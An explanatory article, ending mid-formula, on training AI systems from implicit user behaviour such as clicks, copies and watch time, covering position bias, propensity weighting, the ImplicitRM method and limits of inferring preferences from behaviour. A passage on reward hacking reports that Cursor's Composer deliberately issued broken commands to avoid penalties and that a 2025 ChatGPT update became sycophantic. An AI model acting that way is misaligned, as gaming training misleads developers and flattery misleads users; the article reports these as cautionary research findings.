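# Learning reward signals from user behaviour, and telling whether advice changed it

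## What does it mean to learn a reward from behaviour?

Learning a reward from behaviour means training an AI system on what people do while they use it. A search engine records which result a person opened, a video site records how long the video ran, and a chatbot records whether the person copied the answer or asked again. Developers turn these records into scores and train the system to produce outputs that score higher. The alternative is to ask people what they think, either by paying annotators to compare answers or by putting a thumbs-up button under each reply. Many products use both methods. Learning from behaviour is harder when the system gives advice, because what matters most is what the person does with the advice and how that turns out, and much of this happens where the system can't record it.

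### Policy, reward and the rest of the vocabulary

A woman might tell an assistant that gives everyday advice that she keeps waking at four in the morning. The assistant could suggest giving up coffee after noon, list ten sleep tips, or ask about her medication. The rule that determines which reply she gets is the *policy*. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible reply some probability. The *reward* is a number that scores the reply she gets, and *reinforcement learning* uses this number to change the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the same loop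 for autocompletion in the code editor Cursor, where the policy's actions are suggested edits and the reward depends on whether the programmer accepts them.

Suppose the developers of the sleep assistant set the reward at 1 if the user copies the reply and 0 if she doesn't. In this invented example, 30% of users copy the list of tips and 10% copy the question about medication. A policy that gives each reply half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. A policy that gives the list 90% of the time earns 0.28, so training makes the policy give the list more often. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone slept better. Copying is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers care about.

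During training, a model writes many replies that no user will see, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, on past replies and what users did with them, to predict the reward of a new reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to fit the reward model and then tune the policy to maximise the predicted reward, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Cursor's autocompletion trains directly on users' acceptances and rejections, without a reward model. This method needs *on-policy data*, which is data produced by the current version, so each new version has to go out to users quickly.

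To find out whether a new version does better, developers run an *A/B test*, in which they assign users at random to the old version or the new one and compare what happens. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, patience and quality of sleep, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran one on three versions of a chatbot, each answering at least a million prompts. Such a test compares versions on whatever the developers chose to count. It can't show what the woman would have done about her coffee with no advice, unless one of the groups gets none.

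### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the system asks for or the user volunteers. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from ordinary use that developers read as evidence of a judgement. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, Kelly and Teevan's classic 2003 survey, already listed viewing, copying, editing, replying and purchasing among its observable behaviours. The table below gives the main signals for an advice-giving system, with one explicit signal at the top for comparison.

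| Signal | Kind | What the log holds | How soon | An innocent reason it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or star rating | Explicit | The score the user chose | Seconds, if at all | She liked the friendly tone and never tried the advice |
| Click | Implicit | Which link or item she opened | Seconds | The title promised something else |
| Watch time | Implicit | How long the video played | Minutes | She left the room |
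| Copy | Implicit | The text she copied | Seconds to minutes | She pasted it elsewhere to check a claim she doubted |
| Edit | Implicit | The difference between the draft and what she kept | Minutes to hours | She added a detail the assistant could not have known |
| Follow-up message | Mostly implicit | Her next message and its timing | Seconds to minutes | She asked again because she wanted a second option |
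| Return visit | Implicit | Whether her account became active again | A day to weeks | Her employer requires the tool |
| Later real-world act | Implicit | A purchase, a booking, a reading from a health device | Days to months, or never | She had already decided to do it |

Missing behaviour can also mislead. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a user who never clicked an item may never have seen it, and Wang and colleagues describe a satisfied reader who has no reason to copy a useful answer.

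Signals lower in the table tend to be closer to the purpose of the advice but harder to trace back to the advice itself. A click concerns one item and is recorded at once. *Retention*, the share of users who still use a product after a set time, takes much longer to measure. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if she is active between the eighth and fourteenth day after her first. By then she may have had thirty conversations, and we can't tell from the log which one brought her back. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, similarly object that retention can show that a developer was unhappy with a coding assistant, but only late and without the reason.

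Researchers disagree about which signals are explicit and which are implicit. To leave a heart on a reply from Meta's chatbot, a user holds a finger on the message and picks the symbol, which happens to roughly one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues call this an implicit signal, even though the user is deliberately judging the reply. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) also treats "liking" a post as implicit feedback. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* groups likes with star ratings as explicit feedback, and so does *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large Chinese assistant by researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University. A reader who sees hearts labelled implicit may expect them to be as common as clicks, but they are much rarer.

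A better way to tell implicit from explicit feedback is by what the user was trying to do. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes people who give implicit feedback as doing their own task, perhaps without knowing that the system uses what they do, while people who give explicit feedback know that the system will treat it as an assessment. By this test, a heart or a thumbs-up is explicit.

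The test works less well for words. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." She is both pursuing her task and judging the answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) classes corrections as explicit feedback, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls the feedback in follow-up messages implicit. Both labels are defensible, since such messages range from blunt criticism to rewording the question without comment, and developers often use one classifier to collect them all.

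The line between implicit and explicit feedback also blurs when users know that an app learns from what they do. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people who use Chinese social media apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that many skip or click on purpose to steer what the app shows them next. They call this *intentional implicit feedback*. A person tired of a repetitive feed may skip videos of a kind she normally enjoys, and her skips look the same as those of someone who was bored by the videos.

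### Why developers want behavioural data

Behaviour can provide more feedback than rating buttons do. Nam and colleagues studied 372 developers at Google over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation with a coding assistant. The developers pressed a thumbs button on 0.6% of turns, while automatic analysis of their messages found a positive or negative tone in about 8%. In 40,000 sessions with the Tencent assistant, Hong and colleagues counted 65 uses of the dislike button, against 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. The gap is real, but these counts need some care because a text-similarity rule picked out the repeats, a language model checked them, and a person can repeat a question without being displeased.

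Chat logs also contain more signs of failure than of success. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were renewed attempts that included some feedback on the previous answer, and 1.25% were praise. Recommender systems have roughly the opposite problem. Their logs are full of apparent successes, because a click or a purchase counts in favour of an item and few ordinary actions count clearly against one.

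Behavioural data also costs little to gather. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims called log data "virtually free" compared with laborious user studies. A small program between the search page and the web was enough to record each query, the ranking shown and the links clicked.

It also matters whose judgement the reward reflects. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who work from written guidelines, may not share the priorities of everyday users. At Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make a related point in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post about the company's coding agent. They observe that a simulated person is much harder to build than a simulated computer, so training on real sessions removes a source of error. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) adds that people who edit a draft have a stake in the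 result, and infers that their edits will be of reasonable quality. This seems right up to a point, but someone with a report due tonight will stop editing once the draft is acceptable, even if it could be better.

Finally, behaviour can be recorded without interrupting the user. According to Nam and colleagues, ratings are scarce because users aren't motivated to interrupt their work. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied, so the requests can alter the satisfaction they are meant to measure.

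### From search clicks to coding agents

Learning from user behaviour is decades older than chatbots. In 2003 Kelly and Teevan listed systems that used implicit feedback to recommend films, books, television programmes, news and jobs. They describe a 1994 experiment by Morita and Shinoda in which eight people read and rated some 8,000 newsgroup articles. The best rule for spotting an interesting article was that someone had read it for more than 20 seconds. This rule found 30% of the interesting articles, and 70% of the articles it picked were interesting. Saving or copying an article was unrelated to interest. In web search, Joachims trained a ranking function on clicks, treating a click as evidence only that a link looked better than others the user had seen. Behaviour also depends on the interface, so changing the page changes the data. *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*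 (2018) examines this effect on a film-browsing page.

YouTube is the clearest case of a company changing the signal it rewards. In *YouTube Now* (2012), it explained that its suggestions had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even when viewers then abandoned them, and that it would now favour time spent watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). That account also conceded that watch time is a flawed signal, since people stay up late watching random videos they later regret. Although it had billions of hours of behaviour on record, YouTube began surveying viewers, counted only the watch time they rated four or five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of everyone who had not replied.

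Chang and colleagues note that people seldom follow links in a chatbot's answer, and that it is unclear what it means when they do. Developers have turned instead to follow-up messages, copying and emoji reactions. Chang and colleagues tried mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze, which raised the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a person preferred from 55% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Programming tools have a more natural signal, which is whether the programmer keeps or refuses a suggestion. Cursor can collect many of these signals because its autocompletion handles over 400 million requests a day. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor's measures include whether an edit survives in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Cursor can release a retrained version every five hours.

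### Reading, attribution and optimisation

The woman who wakes at four might copy the advice about coffee and not write again. She may have copied it because she valued it, or to send to her sister as a joke. She may have stopped writing because she slept well, or because she decided to ask someone else. Whether she valued the reply is her *latent preference*, which the system never observes directly, and even that may differ from what is good for her. Reading the signal means inferring the preference from the trace she leaves, with a rough estimate of how often the inference fails.

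Now suppose that two weeks later she has stopped drinking coffee after noon. She did what the assistant advised, which researchers call *adherence*, but she may have planned to cut down anyway. The *effect of advice* is the difference between what users do with it and what the same users would have done without it. If 60 of 100 advised users give up afternoon coffee, and 55 of the same 100 would have done so without the advice, adherence is 60% and the effect is five percentage points. A reward for adherence credits the assistant for all 60. It also favours advice that people were about to follow anyway, and the only way to prevent that is to work out how much of the change the advice caused.

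A signal can stop being informative once a policy is trained on it, because the policy may find ways to earn reward that defeat the reward's purpose. This is called *reward hacking*. Composer, for instance, learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples instead of penalising them. The same can happen with human approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Users in A/B tests before the release had seemed to like the model, but it was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the new reward had probably contributed.

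## What does a click, a copy or a silence tell the system?

Clicks on search results are hard to interpret for many of the same reasons as copied chatbot replies, and researchers have studied clicks for much longer. People click on what they notice as well as what they want.

### Clicks as comparisons

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They paid much less attention to results they had to scroll down to see. Researchers use the term *position bias* for the tendency of results higher on the page to attract more clicks, whatever their merit.

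The first result might simply have been better. To check, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two results for some students, and asked other people to judge which of the two looked more relevant. On the swapped pages, students who clicked only one of the two chose the top result 15 times out of 16 when the judges preferred it, and still chose it 10 times out of 17 when the judges preferred the second. The swapped group was tiny, with five usable eye recordings, but the normal pages showed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that people trust the search engine to put good results at the top.

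Clicks also depend on the competition. When the researchers reversed Google's whole ranking, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant.

Both findings support treating clicks as comparisons between results, as Joachims had done in 2002. Under the rule the researchers tested, a clicked result counts as more relevant than every unclicked result above it, because the user probably saw those and passed over them. If she clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third counts as more relevant than the second, and the fifth as more relevant than the second and fourth. These comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that such comparisons also hold between results from successive searches when a user rewords her query.

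The rule can only favour a lower result over a higher one, so every comparison it produces contradicts the existing order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that a system trained on these comparisons tends to reverse its own ranking. The rule also gives no information when a user clicks only the top result, which is what users do most often.

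### Missing negatives

Silence is common in behavioural data. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found no clicks in 53% of sessions in search logs from the Chinese company Baidu (*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*). Comparing clicked results with skipped ones works only if the user saw both. A television service usually can't tell which programmes a viewer noticed and passed over, so its log records programmes she probably liked but none that she definitely rejected.

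Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, responded by splitting each observation into a preference and a confidence. If a viewer has watched a programme *r* times, her preference is 1 when *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

*c* = 1 + 40*r*.

A programme that a viewer watched twice gets a preference of 1 with confidence 81, and one she never watched gets a preference of 0 with confidence 1. Training multiplies each squared error by its confidence, so an error of the same size counts 81 times as much for the watched programme. Further viewings raise the confidence but not the preference, because the number of viewings is a poor measure of how much someone likes a programme. A person may watch her favourite film once and a tolerable series every week.

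Hu and colleagues tested the idea on four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes, using a logarithmic version of the formula. They also gave less weight to programmes that might have played with nobody watching. The third programme in a row on one channel counted for half, and the fifth for almost nothing. The model then ranked all programmes for each household, and the researchers checked how far down the list the household's new choices from the following week appeared. A random list would put them 50% of the way down on average. The figure was 13.4% when the model was trained directly on viewing counts, 10.5% when it used preferences without confidence, and 8.6% when it used preferences with confidence.

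These figures measure how well the model predicted what people watched, which may differ from what they enjoyed. The method also gives every unwatched programme the same low confidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is crude, since a viewer might miss one programme because it is on an obscure channel and another because it clashes with her favourite. To treat these cases differently, developers need to estimate how likely she was to watch each programme, assuming she would have liked it.

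### Correcting for position

Search engines can estimate this kind of probability, called a *propensity*. In the simplest model, which Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel use, a person clicks a result exactly when she looks at it and finds it relevant. Suppose that people look at position *k* with probability *p*, and that a result there is relevant to a share *r* of them. The expected click rate is *p* × *r*. If each click counts as 1/*p* clicks, the expected total per search becomes

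(*p* × *r*) / *p* = *r*,

and the effect of position disappears. This is *inverse-propensity weighting*.

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. Result A is in first place, where 90% of people look, and 40% would find it relevant. Result B is in fifth place, where 30% look, and 60% would find it relevant. A gets 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 360 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 180, so A seems twice as good. Weighting corrects for position by dividing each result's clicks by the share of people who looked at it. This gives 360 / 0.9 = 400 for A and 180 / 0.3 = 600 for B, which are the numbers of people who would find each one relevant.

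The same weights can score a ranking that nobody has seen yet. A good ranking puts relevant results near the top, so the researchers add up the positions of the relevant results and look for the lowest total. With raw clicks, the current order scores 360 × 1 + 180 × 5 = 1,260, and swapping A and B would raise the total to 1,980. Weighting the clicks makes the swap the better ranking, with a total of 2,600 against 3,400 for the current order. Results without clicks add nothing to either total, so the researchers don't need to know whether the user rejected them or missed them.

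Developers estimate the propensities with a small experiment. The search engine sometimes swaps the top result with one further down, and developers compare how often people click the same result in each place. If a result gets 30 clicks per hundred searches at the top and 10 in fifth place, people look at fifth place a third as often. Developers need only these ratios, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

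The researchers tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. They ran swaps for seven days and trained on three weeks of clicks. They then mixed results from the corrected ranker and an uncorrected one on the same page to see which attracted more clicks. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The method needs plenty of data because a few clicks in rarely seen positions can get large weights. In simulations with little data, the uncorrected method did better unless the researchers capped the weights. Setting a small propensity too low did more harm than setting it too high.

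The model behind the weights allows for some mistaken clicks, but it assumes that people who look at a result click relevant ones more often than irrelevant ones, and that position doesn't affect either rate. Position did affect the students in the 2005 study, who clicked the first result more than the second even though they looked at both. Joachims and colleagues suggest adding this trust in higher-ranked results to the model.

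Results at Baidu were less encouraging. Hager and colleagues found clear position bias in the logs, and correcting for it reliably improved predictions of clicks. But it didn't consistently improve the ranking when experts judged relevance, and the choice of training loss and text features mattered more. Better click prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a ranking that experts consider more relevant. This doesn't prove that the corrections failed, because the experts may not share users' priorities.

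*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows one way a ranker can fit click data exactly without learning which results are relevant. If every result in the log appears under its own unique conditions, the ranker could give every result the top relevance score and attribute all the differences in clicks to the conditions. To rule this out, some results must appear under more than one condition. Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each condition and a line between two points if the same item appeared under both conditions. They prove that relative relevance can be recovered from clicks only if every point is connected to every other, directly or through a chain of lines. Swapping search results adds lines to the graph because the same item then appears under more than one condition.

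### From clicks to copies

A chatbot usually gives one reply at a time, so position matters less. What varies is how often people copy a reply they like. Someone who asks for a recipe may paste it into her notes, while someone who enjoys a chat about her day has little reason to copy any of it. Wang and colleagues built a method called ImplicitRM for this situation. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables:

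copy = preference × action.

In ImplicitRM, preference is 1 if the user liked the reply, and action is 1 if she was in a position to give feedback on it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, describe the same equation for recommender systems, except that the second variable is whether the user saw the item.

Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of casual chat, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the chat they like. ImplicitRM sorts replies into four groups, and the last two columns of the table give the expected number in each group for 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 chat replies.

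| Group | Liked | Would copy if liked | Copied | Factual answers | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 420 | 35 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 280 | 665 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 180 | 15 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 120 | 285 |

Users copy 42% of factual answers and 3.5% of chat replies. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as disliked would therefore rate factual answers twelve times as highly as chat, although users like both equally. Silence is also stronger evidence of dislike after a factual answer than after a chat reply. Users liked 280 of the 580 uncopied factual answers (48%) and 665 of the 965 uncopied chat replies (69%).

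ImplicitRM uses this calculation to train two small networks on top of a language model that stays fixed. One estimates the probability *q* that a user liked a reply, and the other estimates the probability *a* that she would copy it if she liked it. Training alternates between two steps. The first step gives each reply a weight *w*, the current estimate of the probability that the user liked it. For a copied reply, *w* is 1. For an uncopied reply, leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, it is

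*w* = *q*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *qa*).

With the figures in the example, *w* is 0.48 for an uncopied factual answer and 0.69 for uncopied chat. The second step adjusts the preference network to reduce the average of

−[*w* log *q* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *q*)].

This is the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, except that an uncopied reply counts partly as liked and partly as disliked. The action network learns in the same way from the probability that the user would have copied the reply.

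The model covers differences between replies but leaves out differences between people. Most kinds of feedback come from an uneven sample. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list a disease only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends partly on her social and economic position. Among chatbot users, programmers might copy 60% of the replies they like and everyone else 5%. If 200 programmers and 800 other people see two replies to the same question, the first might appeal to 90% of the programmers and 40% of the others, and the second to 40% of the programmers and 90% of the others. The first reply would then get 124 copies and the second 84, even though 500 people like the first and 800 like the second. ImplicitRM's networks take the prompt and the reply as input but get no separate information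 about the user, so they can't correct for this unless the prompt indicates what kind of user wrote it.

### Is the estimate unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would calculate if they knew which replies users liked. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct. In the example, the estimates would have to match the true rates, with users liking 70% of chat replies and copying 5% of the ones they like. Copied replies then contribute 0.035 to the average value of *w* across all chat replies, and the rest contribute 0.965 × 0.69, or about 0.665, which gives the correct total of 0.70.

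But copies reveal only the product of the two probabilities. Suppose the model starts with the false estimate that users like 7% of chat replies and copy half of those they like. The product is still 3.5%, so this estimate fits the log just as well. An uncopied chat reply now gets a weight of 0.07 × 0.5 / 0.965 = 0.036. The average weight is 0.035 + 0.965 × 0.036 = 0.07, so training leaves the false estimate unchanged. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Training could equally produce the estimate that users like every chat reply and copy 3.5% of them. ImplicitRM's formulas stay the same if the two networks swap roles, so the loss doesn't determine which network estimates preference.

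Bekker and colleagues described this problem and a very similar training procedure eight years earlier. If any item can have any propensity, they write, nobody can know whether a missing label comes from a low propensity or a low chance that the item is positive. They therefore require the propensity to depend on fewer features than the preference does, but ImplicitRM feeds the same full representation of the prompt and reply to both networks. Bekker and colleagues also warn that a model can get a perfect score on a closely related loss by predicting that everything is positive.

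The condition that Chen and colleagues proved for search leads to the same conclusion. A search engine can link two positions by showing the same web page in first place and then in fifth, but a chatbot can't present the same reply once as casual chat and once as a factual answer. If the propensity is the same for all chat, copies can still show which chat replies users prefer, but not whether users like chat as much as factual answers. This matters even when training only compares replies to the same prompt, because one prompt can lead to replies of different kinds, such as the sleep assistant's list of tips and its question about medication.

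Developers could solve the problem if they knew the propensities. When labels are always positive, Bekker and colleagues count each labelled item as 1/*e* positives, where *e* is its propensity, and subtract the extra ones from the negatives. With a propensity of 5%, each copied chat reply counts as 20 liked replies, 19 of which are subtracted from the uncopied replies. The 35 copies therefore count as 700 liked replies, leaving 965 − 35 × 19 = 300 disliked ones, which is correct. The estimate would be noisy because it rests on so few copies.

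When the propensities are unknown, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the task ill-defined and looks for extra assumptions that would make it possible. One sufficient assumption is that each kind of reply includes some that users are certain to like. If users copied the chat replies they were certain to like only 5% of the time, the propensity for chat would be 5%. Researchers could also ask a random sample of users whether they liked each kind of reply, but this takes some of the effort that implicit feedback was supposed to avoid.

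### How ImplicitRM performed

The ImplicitRM experiments simulated copying instead of observing users. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with explicit ratings, converted the ratings into liked and disliked, and hid some of the positive labels to imitate missing copies. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the original labels. The table gives the share of variation in the labels that each method explained (R²), where 1 would be perfect.

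| Dataset | Uncopied treated as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but its lead over the best alternative was small, and a competing method, SelectMix, had a smaller average error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Most of the improvement over the simplest method came from recognising that users may have liked a reply even if no copy was recorded, which the best competitors also do. The advantage over the simplest method shrank as more of the liked replies had a recorded copy. On UltraFeedback, it fell from about 0.65 when 10% of them did to 0.10 when 90% did.

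The simulation also left out the problem the method was meant to solve, that users may copy some kinds of liked reply more often than others. The chance of action depended on whether the reply was liked, not on whether it was a factual answer or casual chat. Random masking then set the overall share of liked replies with a recorded copy. Every liked reply had roughly the same chance of a copy, so ranking replies by copy rate already put them in the right order. When Wang and colleagues stopped the action network from learning, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22, which they took as evidence that propensities differ between replies. But freezing the network at the wrong value could cause the same drop.

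They also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, one of the two, a Qwen2.5 model, had a safety score of 0.93 after training with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with its best competitor and 0.84 with the simplest reward model, as judged by another language model. The reward in this test came from labels of how severe a harm was, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could learn what its users like from what they copy.

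Even if the propensities are right, Wang and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that every copy means the user liked the reply. They leave accidental copies to future work. The assumption also fails when people deliberately copy an answer to check a claim they doubt, and weighting those copies more heavily would make the error larger.

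## Does what people do show what they want?

Even if a video service recorded exactly which videos a viewer noticed, which she watched and for how long, it would still have to work out what she wanted. She might have watched until two in the morning while wishing she had gone to bed at eleven.

### From choices to rewards

Economists often assume that people's choices show their preferences, so someone who could have had tea but took coffee prefers coffee. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) traces this idea, called *revealed preference*, to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. It contrasts this with *stated preference*, which is what people say they prefer when asked. YouTube's watch-time records show revealed preferences, and its viewer surveys collect stated ones.

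*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem, which is to find the reward from behaviour assumed to be optimal. Behaviour never identifies a single reward, because doubling every reward leaves the same actions best, and any behaviour is optimal if every action earns zero. Researchers therefore need another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

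People also make mistakes, so many researchers assume noisy choices instead of perfect ones. In the usual model, the probability that a person picks option *c*, which has reward *r*(*c*), is

P(*c*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*c*)) / (the sum of exp(*β* × *r*) over all her options).

The number *β* describes how reliably she picks the better option. If one option is worth 2 and the other 1, she picks the better one 50% of the time when *β* is 0, 73% when *β* is 1, and 99% when *β* is 5.

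Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this formula to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice between outcomes. The researcher has to specify which options the person had and what the system would have done under each. In one of their cases, a person switches off a robot that would have carried on if she had done nothing. Suppose that stopping is worth 0, and that carrying on is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2. With *β* at 1, she would switch the robot off 12% of the time if carrying on is worth +2, and 88% of the time if it is worth −2. Once she has switched it off, the probability that carrying on was worth −2 rises from 50% to 88%.

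The same method covers physical corrections, spoken instructions and the state of a room, since a spotless carpet suggests people have avoided walking on it. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, and a user who abandons a chatbot could have reworded her question. Jeon and colleagues also cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. Similarly, a thumbs-down on a decent answer may mean the user expected a better one.

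Conclusions about what a person wants depend on correctly listing the options they chose from. Treating every search result as an option would count results the user never saw as rejected. Joachims's rule for clicks was designed to avoid this mistake. Jeon and colleagues warn that unrecorded options are easy to get wrong, and that a mistaken model of the person can produce a worse reward than one a designer would write by hand.

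The noisy model also handles habits badly. Suppose a viewer would be better off asleep but watches another video every night. We compare two hypotheses, that the video is worth 1 more to her than sleep and that it is worth 1 less. With *β* at 1, she would watch 73% of the time under the first and 27% of the time under the second, so each night multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7, and after ten nights they are 22,000 to 1. The model treats mistakes as random, and random mistakes would rarely all go the same way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work on this failure, which occurs because people depart from rationality in systematic ways.

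### Separating goals from biases

A natural response is to estimate the viewer's biases along with her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns her reward into actions, including all her biases and errors. A planner and a reward fit the evidence if together they produce the behaviour she shows. At least four explanations fit a viewer who always watches another video:

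| How she chooses | Worth of another video | Worth of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the option worth most | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the option worth least | −1 | 0 |
| Watches, whatever the options are worth | 0 | 0 |
| Gives in to temptation at night | 0 | 1 |

Revealed preference assumes the first explanation, and the second is its mirror image. Every explanation has such a mirror image. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that does with a reward whatever *p* would do with the negative of that reward. Then

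(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*),

so a person who maximises a reward and a person who minimises its negative act alike in every situation. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in any circumstances. ImplicitRM had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since copies revealed only the product of preference and action.

An assistant that guesses the wrong reward can lose a lot of value. *Regret* is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem which implies that, if an assistant has no information about the right reward, then for any policy it follows there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

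Scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones, and it sounds contrived to say that a woman carefully picks whatever she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, that explanation is about as simple as saying she picks what she likes most, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

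The third explanation in the table, "she does what she does, and nothing matters to her", does even better. Running an explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The third explanation adds almost nothing to that program. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

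The results about the mirror image and the empty explanation hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with examples.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and which of their actions were mistakes, and these judgements often agree. The two researchers conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. One modest assumption is that people don't systematically choose what they like least. This rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which people want the opposite of what they choose.

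Other evidence can help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have decided from his confident manner that he will. Both explanations fit her action, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she had reasoned from the cards or from his manner. Watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards would also help, although we would still rely on assumptions about how people behave.

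The impossibility result therefore applies to a learner that has only behaviour to go on. Developers know much more about people, such as that they need sleep and sometimes regret how they spent an evening. But these modest assumptions don't settle whether a particular hour of viewing was a pleasure or a lapse of self-control, and a developer needs to know that to choose a reward.

### A user with two selves

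Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, and assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. They compare the user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may make things worse, because the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

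In the model, the user looks at one item after another. While her reflective self is interested, each item gives her an average value *v* and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the probability that she is still interested is *q*, so she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. There is also a probability *p* that her impulsive self moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content. Once her reflective self has had enough, she stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which cost her time and give her nothing. In total,

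session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

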